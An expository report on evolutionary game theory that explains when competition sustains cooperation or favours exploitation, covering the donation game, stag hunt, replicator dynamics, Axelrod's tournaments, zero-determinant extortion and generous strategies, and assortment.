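# When competition sustains cooperation and when it selects for exploitation

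## What do cooperation, exploitation and selection mean here?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members do better or worse depending on how the others behave. It began in biology, where R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why so many mammals have roughly as many males as females. Members of the rarer sex have more grandchildren on average, which corrects any imbalance. John Maynard Smith and George Price turned this kind of reasoning into a field with a 1973 paper on why animals so seldom fight to the death. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have since taken it up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives two of the reasons: the "evolution" can be a change in beliefs and norms rather than genes, and the models assume much less rationality than classical game theory does.

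Competition among animals, firms or computer programs can reward either those who help their partners or those who take from them. Researchers have long tried to work out when each happens. Doing so requires a few terms, most of which come from two games.

### A conflict of interest and a problem of trust

Cooperation means paying a cost so that another party gains more than the cost. Defection means withholding that help while remaining free to receive it. The donation game contains nothing else: each of two players may pay c to give the other b, with b larger than c. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated it with b = 3 and c = 1, which gives one player these payoffs:

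| Donation game | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Defecting is better by 1 either way, because a cooperator gives up 1 and a player's choice in a single round doesn't affect what the other player gives. Two players who both reason this way will defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

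The donation game is the simplest prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind that name, a jailer questions two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they do worse than if both had kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the payoffs can stand for any goals, not just selfish ones. Two people pursuing different good causes can therefore face the same dilemma.

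A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The outcome of an equilibrium need not be good. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the donation game.

The stag hunt looks similar and works quite differently. The story is Rousseau's: hunters can take a deer if everyone stays at his post, and a hare runs past. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave it these numbers:

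| Stag hunt | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

In this game, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so there are two Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the one where they hunt stag. But hunting stag is risky, because it does at least as well as hunting hare on average only if the other hunter is at least 75% likely to turn up (4 × 0.75 = 3). A player who thinks the chance is 50% expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and sensibly hunts hare.

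So a believable promise to cooperate solves the stag hunt, where the problem is coordination. It doesn't help in a single round of the donation game, where the players' interests conflict, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains an extra 1 by defecting.

Which game people are in can depend on small physical details. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the social contract*, puts two men in a rowboat with dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, each prefers to row whatever the other does, so there is no problem to solve. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to row only if the other does.

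### Taking and not giving

In this report, a strategy is extractive, or exploitative, if it gains by lowering someone else's payoff and creates less value than it takes. The Hawk strategy in Maynard Smith and Price's game of Hawks and Doves is an example. Two animals want a resource worth V. Two Doves share it equally. A Hawk fights for it, and a Dove that meets a Hawk retreats with nothing. Two Hawks fight until one suffers an injury costing C. If V = 2 and C = 4, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 instead of the 1 it would have got by sharing, while the Dove gets 0 instead of 1, so no value is created. When two Hawks meet, they average −1 each.

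With these numbers, the population settles at half Hawks (the general share is V/C). The average payoff is then 0.5, compared with 1 in a population of Doves, so extraction has consumed half the value of the resource. Hawks also average 0.5, so they earn no more than the Doves.

Simple defection in the donation game is milder than extraction. A defector who gives a stranger nothing leaves him where he was, and if the stranger loses 1, it is through his own gift. The distinction is less clear once help has become the custom, because withdrawing it then leaves a partner 3 worse off to save 1. Whether an act counts as extraction therefore depends on what the other party would have had without it, which payoff rankings alone do not settle. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) similarly argue in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* that, in nature, payoffs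 in the order of a prisoner's dilemma can describe a parasite and its host, where one side gains, or two competitors who both lose by the contact.

### Selection without a chooser

Selection is any process by which strategies that earn more become more common. The standard model of it is the replicator dynamics, the rule that a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population that is well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet anyone, and let each pair play the donation game once. Then:

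- a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average,
- a defector earns 3x,
- the average over everybody is 2x.

The rule says $dx/dt = x\,[(3x-1) - 2x]$, which simplifies to $dx/dt = -x(1-x)$. The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any starting point. Solving the equation from a start of 19 cooperators to every defector gives:

| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
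|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.85 | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| 2.94 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5.89 | 5% | −0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 7.54 | 1% | −0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

*Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) reports a numerical run that starts from the same 19-to-1 majority and ends the same way. The last two columns show that defectors always earn more than cooperators, while everyone's earnings steadily fall. Everyone would earn 2 if all cooperated, but the equation compares strategies only with others present in the population, so that possible payoff doesn't affect which strategy spreads.

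Selection doesn't require intentions either, so a strategy can spread without anyone wanting it to. A strategy's share of the population can grow because animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, or because people copy those who do better. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that if each player looks at one random other and adopts that player's strategy with a probability proportional to how much more it earned, the result is again the replicator dynamics. Bankruptcy has a comparable effect on firms, since a practice that loses money disappears along with the firms that keep to it. So does training on an AI system, since it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. These last two fit less closely, because bankruptcy removes only firms that fall below a threshold, and training alters one system where evolution replaces many.

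The equation has limits. Copying cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so a population of only cooperators stays that way until a defector arrives. In games with more than two strategies, some other plausible learning rules can keep alive a strategy that is worse than another in every situation.

Tarnita and Traulsen raise a more fundamental objection, which is that the replicator dynamics assumes the game is the only source of differences in growth. In their example with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperators survive alongside defectors as long as they grow more than 25% faster when left to themselves. Yeast seems to be a real case. Some cells make an enzyme that breaks table sugar into glucose, and about 99% of the glucose diffuses away to other cells, so theory predicted that the producers would die out. In the laboratory they coexisted with non-producers, which Tarnita and Traulsen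 attribute largely to the 1% that producers keep. They still accept the replicator equation as a reasonable choice for human social behaviour. Its result for the donation game is best taken as a baseline for when only the game affects growth, everyone meets everyone, and nobody meets twice.

### What it takes to be stable

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Write π(A|B) for what A earns against B. Maynard Smith's definition asks that, for every alternative M, the established strategy S satisfy one of two conditions:

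- π(S|S) > π(M|S), so that the newcomer does worse against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself; or
- π(S|S) = π(M|S) and π(S|M) > π(M|M), so that the two tie there and the established strategy does better against the newcomer.

The second condition covers newcomers that do as well as the residents while rare and could otherwise spread by chance. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when played against itself, but some of these equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

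In the donation game, defection passes the test because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 while the defectors earn 0. Cooperation fails because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 while the cooperators earn 2. In the stag hunt, both strategies pass. Under the replicator dynamics, stag hunting spreads if more than 75% of the population already hunts stag and dies out below that. Skyrms concludes that under these dynamics, a population in which everyone hunts hare cannot switch to hunting stag, although everyone would gain.

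### Small populations and the 1/N benchmark

All of this assumes an infinite population, where luck averages out. Real populations are finite, so a single newcomer may take over by chance or die out despite being fitter. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, model this with N individuals. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member. If strategies don't affect fitness, each individual is equally likely to be the one whose descendants eventually fill the population, so a newcomer takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours a newcomer whose chance of taking over is higher than 1/N and opposes one whose chance is lower.

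Their exact formula applies to the donation game. In a population of ten where the game supplies a tenth of each individual's fitness, a neutral newcomer has a 10% chance of taking over. A lone cooperator among nine defectors has about a 4.9% chance, and a lone defector among nine cooperators has about a 16.6% chance. So cooperation can take over by luck here, but it is unlikely to.

Helping also puts a cooperator at a greater disadvantage in a small population. A cooperator cannot receive its own gift, so it always has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. In a population of N, it therefore falls behind a defector by 1 + 3/(N − 1). The gap is 1.03 in a population of 100 and 1.33 in a population of ten. In a population of two, it is 4, because the cooperator gives up 1 and its only rival gains 3.

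A strategy can also beat the 1/N benchmark when the strategy it invades is evolutionarily stable. Nowak and colleagues derive a condition for beating 1/N when payoffs affect fitness only slightly. With Skyrms's stag hunt numbers, a lone hare hunter among stag hunters meets that condition at every population size, even though stag hunting is evolutionarily stable by the ordinary definition. The hare hunter starts at a disadvantage in all but the smallest groups, but chance only has to carry hare hunting past a quarter of the population before selection favors it. For a lone stag hunter among hare hunters, chance would have to carry stag hunting past three quarters.

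### Three kinds of competition

The word "competition" covers at least three things. Suppose two bakeries consider helping each other, say by lending an oven when one breaks down.

Competition for survival determines who is still there next year. If the bakeries are in different towns and both face rising rents, the loan may save one without endangering the other. If they share a town that can support only one bakery, the lender may be putting itself out of business. *Human cooperation* (2013), an article co-written by Martin Nowak, distinguishes how individuals interact to earn their payoffs from how they compete to reproduce.

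When people compete for partners or customers, they compete to be chosen. A baker known for lending ovens and giving honest weight may attract suppliers and buyers whom a stingier baker loses, and then what the baker gives up to help others comes back as later business. In one of Skyrms's models, hunters who can learn whom to hunt with come to do well by hunting stag, although hunters paired at random in the same game usually end up hunting hare.

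In a competition for rank, such as a prize for the best bakery in the county, success depends on relative payoff, which is a player's own payoff minus its rivals'. A bakery can therefore gain as much by wrecking a rival's oven as by improving its own bread. Giving up 1 unit of payoff to provide a rival with 3 lowers the giver's relative payoff by 4. The same generous act can be prudent, profitable or ruinous depending on the contest, so competition can breed selfishness in some contests and reward service in others.

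### Whose payoff counts

The payoff tables above show payoffs only for the players, so they leave out any harm that cooperation does to others. In the jailer's story, the two suspects cooperate by keeping quiet. If they are guilty of something serious, their success is bad for everyone else. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high similarly harm their customers.

Adding a third person to the donation game can show this. Suppose an outsider loses 5 whenever both players cooperate. The players still gain 2 each, so their behaviour towards each other fully meets the definition of cooperation, but the three people together lose 1. The arrangement is extractive towards the outsider because it takes 5 from them and yields only 4 for the players. Anything that makes the players' cooperation more stable also makes the outsider's loss more stable.

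## When strategies meet repeatedly, do cooperators or extortionists win?

In a single round of the donation game, defecting always gives a player the higher payoff. But if the same two players have a chance δ, the discount factor, of playing again after every round, each can decide whether to help based on what the other did in the previous round. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. (δ can also be the weight a player gives the next round relative to the current one, and the arithmetic is the same.) The simplest such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

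Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns b − c every round, or (b − c)/(1 − δ) over the whole game. A player who always defects earns b in the first round and nothing after it. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{b-c}{1-\delta} \ge b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

With b = 3 and c = 1, steady cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat only if the chance of another round is at least one third. At δ = 0.9, where a game lasts ten rounds on average, steady cooperation yields 20 on average and steady defection yields 3. Under the same condition, a player does no better by defecting once and then cooperating through the retaliation to restore mutual cooperation, because any defection against tit-for-tat gains c now and loses b one round later.

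The players must also be unsure when the game will end. If both know that round ten is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round nine either, and so on back to the first round.

The same reasoning also supports outcomes other than full cooperation. By the folk theorem, any pair of average payoffs that a repeated game can produce is an equilibrium outcome if it gives each player more than that player could secure alone and δ is close enough to 1. In the donation game, a player can secure 0 by never helping. If Ann helps in every round and Bob only in every second one, Ann averages 0.5 and Bob averages 2.5. When any departure ends all help for good, Ann still does better by continuing than by quitting, as long as δ is above about 0.77. Permanent mutual defection is also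 an equilibrium, at any δ. Sellers in a cartel can use the same kind of threat to keep prices high.

Larger groups are harder still because, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* points out, one player has very little control over the others. Someone who stops paying into a common fund, for example, punishes the people who paid along with those who didn't.

### A foothold among defectors

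Suppose a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and everyone is equally likely to meet anyone. Two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) from each other. One who meets a defector loses c in the first round and then stops helping, so the defector gains b once. Comparing the two averages shows that tit-for-tat spreads if

$$x > \frac{c(1-\delta)}{\delta(b-c)}.$$

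| Chance of another round (δ) | Average number of rounds | Share that tit-for-tat must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each defector and gains 20 with each other tit-for-tat player, so even a small minority of them can spread among defectors. Repetition has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each strategy does best when it is common.

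The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world and can resist invasion once established. Both claims need qualification. A lone tit-for-tat player in a large population of defectors loses, so the first few must meet each other more often than they would by chance. Unconditional cooperators do exactly as well among tit-for-tat players as the tit-for-tat players do, so tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. Unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

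### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod had also tested reciprocity by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got 0. Every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won in a field of 14. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported that tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first.

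Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it can never defect more often than its opponent, and the best it can do in a match is tie. It won because both players scored highly in most of its matches. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, answering a defection at once, forgiving straight afterwards, not trying to outdo its opponent and being easy to understand.

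The final tournament code has not survived, but the programs have. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions and a program by Otto Borufsen about 31%, so with different random draws Borufsen's program could well have won the original tournament. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it tries to break out of runs of retaliation, and every 25 turns it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile.

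The programs also cooperated in 75% of their moves, and Knight and colleagues think this is because many entrants had designed theirs to get along with something like tit-for-tat. When they added one to four later strategies to the original field, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the resulting tournaments. When they added all 209 later strategies they had, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the original entries, in 16th place.

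A tournament differs from evolution because weak programs stay in it to the end, so strong ones can keep gaining from them. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes follow-up simulations in which weak programs did not last to the end. These simulations almost always ended with a population of mutually cooperating strategies in which tit-for-tat was prominent.

### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

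The programs in Axelrod's tournaments never made a move by mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until one of them makes another mistake. Over a long enough game they cooperate only half the time, however rare the mistakes are, because each player copies the other's errors. In the running example, each earns an average of 1 a round instead of 2.

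Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by overlooking some defections. With b = 3 and c = 1, it can overlook up to two in three (in general, a fraction 1 − c/b) before defecting becomes more profitable than cooperating. At that limit, a permanent defector earns 2 a round, the same as a cooperator. Two players who both forgive at this rate, and who each make the wrong move 1% of the time, still cooperate in about 98.5% of rounds.

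Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. When two Pavlov players meet, a mistake leads both to defect once and then return to cooperating. Pavlov also exploits unconditional cooperators, because after one accidental defection it keeps defecting against them. This prevents them from accumulating as they can among tit-for-tat players. Pavlov is weaker against permanent defectors because it cooperates again after every round of mutual defection. A permanent defector therefore collects 3 every other round, for an average of 1.5. That is less than the 2 from cooperating, but if b were less than twice c, defecting would earn more.

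When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with 1% of moves flipped at random, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed a lot. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat, and the winner cooperated slightly less than the average program. They add that the comparison is a bit unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

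### How one player can enforce an unequal share

Ann and Bob's lopsided bargain works only if both of them keep to it. Researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy could let one player impose such a bargain on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that do this while remembering only the last round.

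Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p<sub>CC</sub> after both players cooperated, p<sub>CD</sub> after only its user did, p<sub>DC</sub> after only the other did, and p<sub>DD</sub> after neither did. Let v<sub>CC</sub>, v<sub>CD</sub>, v<sub>DC</sub> and v<sub>DD</sub> be the shares of rounds that end in each of these ways over a very long game with no discounting. The user cooperates in a share v<sub>CC</sub> + v<sub>CD</sub> of all rounds. The four probabilities produce that same share, so it must also equal p<sub>CC</sub>v<sub>CC</sub> + p<sub>CD</sub>v<sub>CD</sub> + p<sub>DC</sub>v<sub>DC</sub> + p<sub>DD</sub>v<sub>DD</sub>. Subtracting one from the other gives

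$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{DD} = 0.$$

This is true whatever the opponent does. Now, each player's average payoff is also a weighted sum of the four v's, with the payoffs for the four outcomes as weights. The user can therefore choose the p's so that the coefficients in the equation equal α times her own payoffs plus β times the opponent's plus a constant γ. The equation then becomes

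$$\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = 0,$$

where s<sub>X</sub> is her average payoff and s<sub>Y</sub> is her opponent's. She has tied the two together without his having any say in it.

This short proof follows *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013). Press and Dyson wrote the payoffs as determinants in which one column depends only on the user's strategy. These strategies are called zero-determinant because Press and Dyson chose that column to make the determinant zero. The four p's have to lie between 0 and 1, so not every combination of α, β and γ is possible.

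Suppose the user wants her gain over mutual defection to be three times the other player's, an extortion factor of 3. Mutual defection gives both players 0 in the donation game, so she needs s<sub>X</sub> − 3s<sub>Y</sub> = 0. Her payoffs for the four outcomes are 2, −1, 3 and 0, and his are 2, 3, −1 and 0. Subtracting three times his from hers gives −4, −10, 6 and 0. Dividing by ten keeps the p's between 0 and 1, and they are 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0. So she returns help 60% of the time and never helps someone who has just defected.

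| The other player helps | The extortioner helps | The extortioner earns | The other player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% of the time | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Half the time, at random | 30% of the time | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

Each time the other player helps, he gives up 1 and gets back 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. His best reply is therefore to help every time, even though the extortioner gains three times as much as he does. The strategy is extractive because, compared with mutual cooperation, the extortioner gains 0.4 and the other player loses 1.2, although the other player is still better off than if neither had helped.

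As the extortion factor rises, the rate at which the extortioner returns help falls towards one third. At that rate, the other player only breaks even by cooperating and so has no reason to do it. A factor of 1 gives tit-for-tat. Some zero-determinant strategies fix the other player's payoff, whatever that player does, at any level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. For example, generous tit-for-tat that forgives a defection two thirds of the time fixes the opponent's payoff at 2. No strategy can fix its user's own payoff in this way.

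A longer memory doesn't help an extortionist's victim. Press and Dyson proved that when one player remembers only the last round, any longer-memory strategy the opponent uses could be replaced by a one-round strategy without changing the first player's score. Ethan Akin later proved that the extortionist's control over payoffs holds against any opponent, as Ueda (2026) recounts in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*.

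Learning doesn't help either, if it just means moving towards whatever scores better. In a simulation with Axelrod's payoffs, Press and Dyson let an opponent adjust his strategy in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run he ended up giving the extortioner the highest score she could get, 3.94, and got 1.59 himself. They had no general proof that this must happen, but they argued that only a player with a theory of mind, meaning one who realises that the extortioner might change her strategy in response to his, has a reason to refuse. He is then in an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both worse off. Refusing gets him nothing if the extortioner has set her strategy and won't revise it.

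### Why extortion wins matches and loses populations

An extortioner never earns less than her opponent. But a strategy spreads through a population according to what it earns against everyone, and as it spreads, it plays against itself more often. If two extortioners each demand three times the other's gain, both can succeed only if both gain 0. Eventually one of them fails to return help, the other stops helping too, and neither ever helps again.

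These are the average payoffs per round in long games without mistakes, for b = 3, c = 1 and an extortion factor of 3:

| Strategy | It earns from an extortioner | An extortioner earns from it | It earns from its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Pavlov | 0.31 | 0.92 | 2 |

Pavlov displaces extortioners even though an extortioner scores three times as much as Pavlov when the two meet. When extortioners are common, a Pavlov player earns 0.31 against them, while they earn 0 against each other. Once Pavlov is common, its players earn 2 against each other, while an extortioner earns only 0.92 against them. Tit-for-tat also displaces extortioners, because it ties with them and does well against other tit-for-tat players.

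Unconditional cooperators are the only strategy in the table that extortioners can exploit for long. In a mixture of the two, extortioners settle at a third of the population, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.6. An unconditional defector entering this mixture would earn 2 and spread.

The number of players matters because an extortioner has an advantage only over her current opponent. Consider one Pavlov player among extortioners in a population of M. He earns 0.31 from each of them. Each extortioner earns 0.92 from him and nothing from the other extortioners, for an average of 0.92/(M − 1). He therefore scores higher than they do whenever M is above 4. With M = 2, the two players meet only each other, and the extortioner scores higher. Hilbe and colleagues found that, in general, M must be above one plus the extortion factor for the Pavlov player to be ahead. In their simulations,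 where any strategy with a one-round memory could appear by mutation, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten, and the average payoff rose with population size.

Extortion can even help cooperation spread. A lone Pavlov player among permanent defectors loses 0.5 a round, so Pavlov has trouble spreading. Extortioners earn exactly as much as defectors in such a population, so they can replace them by chance, and Pavlov can then replace the extortioners. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, a population with only defectors and Pavlov players mostly defected. When extortion was also available, Pavlov became the most common strategy in all but small populations.

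Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, reached a similar conclusion about a strategy that fixes the opponent's score. With Axelrod's payoffs, their example holds every opponent to 2. It beats Pavlov by 2.45 to 2, but it also holds its own kind to 2, while Pavlov players get 3 from each other. Pavlov drove it to extinction from every starting share they tried. They also found that the strategy doesn't survive mutation well, because almost any change to its four probabilities breaks the exact relation between them. Populations that started with it evolved into something else. This happened even at mutation rates that favoured a generous cooperator that the strategy could beat when neither was mutating.

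### When the victims belong to another population

All of this depends on extortioners having to play each other. If the two sides of the game come from separate populations, such as hosts and their microbes or buyers and sellers, an extortioner meets only potential victims. Extortion can still fail there, because once extortioners have trained the other side to cooperate unconditionally, each of them could earn even more by giving nothing back. When they do, the other side has no reason to keep cooperating.

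Evolving slowly can protect them from this. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with its own 25 microbes, playing the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Both species ended up defecting when they evolved at a similar pace. When the microbes evolved 500 times as fast, they gained at first by cheating their hosts, but in the long run the hosts came to use extortion, the microbes adapted by cooperating, and the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus. Biologists call it the Red King effect when the side that adapts more slowly gets the larger share. The slow side barely reacts, much like Press and Dyson's player who has gone to lunch, so the fast side can only adjust to the slow side's strategy.

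The published graphs present one typical run for each speed, so they show that this can happen but not how large the difference in speed has to be.

### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which accept the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation, whereas extortionate strategies claim the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. Their χ is the other player's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff divided by the generous player's larger shortfall. It is the inverse of Press and Dyson's extortion factor, so a factor of 3 in Press and Dyson's notation is a χ of 1/3 in Stewart and Plotkin's.

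In the running example, one generous strategy with χ = 0.6 always returns help and forgives two defections in nine. Against it, a permanent defector earns 0.67 a round and the generous strategy earns −0.22, which are 1.33 and 2.22 short of the cooperative payoff of 2. The defector outscores the generous strategy but would have earned three times as much by cooperating.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer has more than the neutral 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players who use it. For payoffs that affect fitness only slightly, they proved that a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible newcomer when

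$$\frac{N+1}{2N-1} \le \chi < 1.$$

The lower limit on χ is 0.58 for ten players and 0.51 for a hundred, and approaches one half as the population grows. With two players it equals 1, so no value of χ qualifies, which is consistent with extortion doing well in very small groups. In the proof, a newcomer who falls short by L against the established players makes them fall short by L/χ. Even if newcomers cooperate perfectly with each other, selection doesn't favour them as long as (N + 1)L/χ is at most (2N − 1)L. The L cancels, leaving the condition on χ.

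So a strategy can be too generous. For strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, χ = 1/2 means overlooking two defections in seven, or about 29%. Generous tit-for-tat that forgives two thirds of defections is far more lenient. It keeps a defector from earning more than a cooperator would, but he can still lower its users' payoffs without lowering his own, which gives him an advantage in a population.

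Stewart and Plotkin then simulated populations in which random new strategies kept appearing, again with B = 3 and C = 1. Except in very small populations, selection strongly favoured generosity: populations spent over 100 times as much time near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Extortion did worse than chance in the same runs. Only a small fraction of all possible strategies lie near the robust generous ones, so the populations could still have spent most of their time elsewhere.

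Game theorists now often sort strategies for repeated games into partners and rivals. A partner is willing to cooperate fully and makes sure the other player cannot gain by doing anything else. A rival makes sure the other player never ends up ahead. Generous strategies are partners and extortion strategies are rivals, and the results above suggest that partners do well in large populations and rivals in single matches.

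A strategy can sustain mutual cooperation and also keep its opponent from outscoring it in the long run. Tit-for-tat does both as long as nobody makes a mistake. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search for strategies that do both even when players make mistakes. A tiny fraction of the strategies that remember three rounds qualified. One of them, called CAPRI, cooperates while both players are cooperating, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, punishes the other player's mistakes once, takes any chance to restore cooperation and otherwise defects. In evolutionary simulations it beat other strategies under a wide range of conditions, including different population sizes. This suggests that some of the conflict between doing well in individual matches and spreading through a population comes from players' short memories.

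### People against extortionate programs

Press and Dyson expected that a person who understood the situation, unlike a hill-climbing algorithm, would consider refusing to be extorted. In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested this by having students play against computer programs with extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs outscored the people they faced. But many of those people withheld cooperation, even though this cost them money, so the generous programs earned more on average than the extortionate ones.

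Zhijian Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2016, in long games where players knew they were facing a computer. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated with both at similar rates. Press and Dyson's argument would explain the difference, since there is little point in punishing a program that will never change its strategy. But the longer games also gave people more time to discover that cooperating earned them more, so knowing about the computer may account for only part of the difference.

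### Cooperating with equals and exploiting the weak

The programs that win the largest tournaments today are mostly trained by algorithms rather than designed by people, and they behave neither like tit-for-tat nor like Press and Dyson's extortioners. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues used evolutionary and similar algorithms to train strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all of the trained strategies won standard tournaments against that collection. In the 272-program tournament that Knight and colleagues ran, which included Axelrod's original entries, trained strategies took seven of the top eight places. They cooperated readily with one another but much less with lower-ranked programs, which they seem to have exploited.

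Zero-determinant strategies did less well as a group. When Knight and colleagues added several of them to Axelrod's original field, a generous one came first and tit-for-tat came fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

These rankings don't show which strategies are best in general. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the conditions. The traits that tended to help included reciprocating, adjusting to how cooperative the field was, and being a little envious, which Axelrod had advised against. Exploiting weak strategies also works better in a tournament than in an evolving population, where those strategies would soon disappear.

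A strategy that exploits strangers and cooperates with its own kind would avoid the main weakness of extortion. Adami and Hintze modelled this by giving users of their score-fixing strategy a tag to recognise each other. Against opponents that always defect, the strategy then takes over once it makes up more than 20% of the population. If the opponents can also recognise each other, and cooperate only among themselves, the strategy must exceed 69% to take over. Opponents may also learn to imitate the tag, so Adami and Hintze expected any such advantage to be short-lived.

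Strategies can evolve this kind of recognition without anyone designing it. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) took 164 strategies, including some they had trained for the purpose, and studied contests between pairs of them in small evolving populations. Some of the trained strategies had evolved a handshake, a sequence of moves they used to identify their own kind, and these were the best at resisting invasion. The best invaders were strategies trained simply to earn as much as possible.

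## How does it matter who meets whom and who competes with whom?

In repeated games, players can direct their help to those who helped them before. Cooperation can also survive among players who meet only once and remember nothing, as long as enough of their help happens to reach other cooperators.

### Help that reaches other helpers

Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators more often than chance would give. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds it to the donation game with a method he credits to the biologist Alan Grafen. Each individual has a fraction r of its interactions with its own type and the rest with random members of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, then:

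- a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x and always pays c, so it earns b[r + (1 − r)x] − c,
- a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x, so it earns b(1 − r)x.

The difference between the two is rb − c, so cooperators do better when

$$rb > c.$$

The quantity r is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must be above one third.

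This condition does not depend on the share x, so unconditional cooperators with enough assortment can spread from any starting share, whereas tit-for-tat needs a minimum share of the population before it can spread. At r = 0.5, the replicator equation for the running example becomes $dx/dt = 0.5\,x(1-x)$. Cooperators then rise from 5% to 95% in 11.8 units of time, whereas without assortment they fall from 95% to 5% in 5.89.

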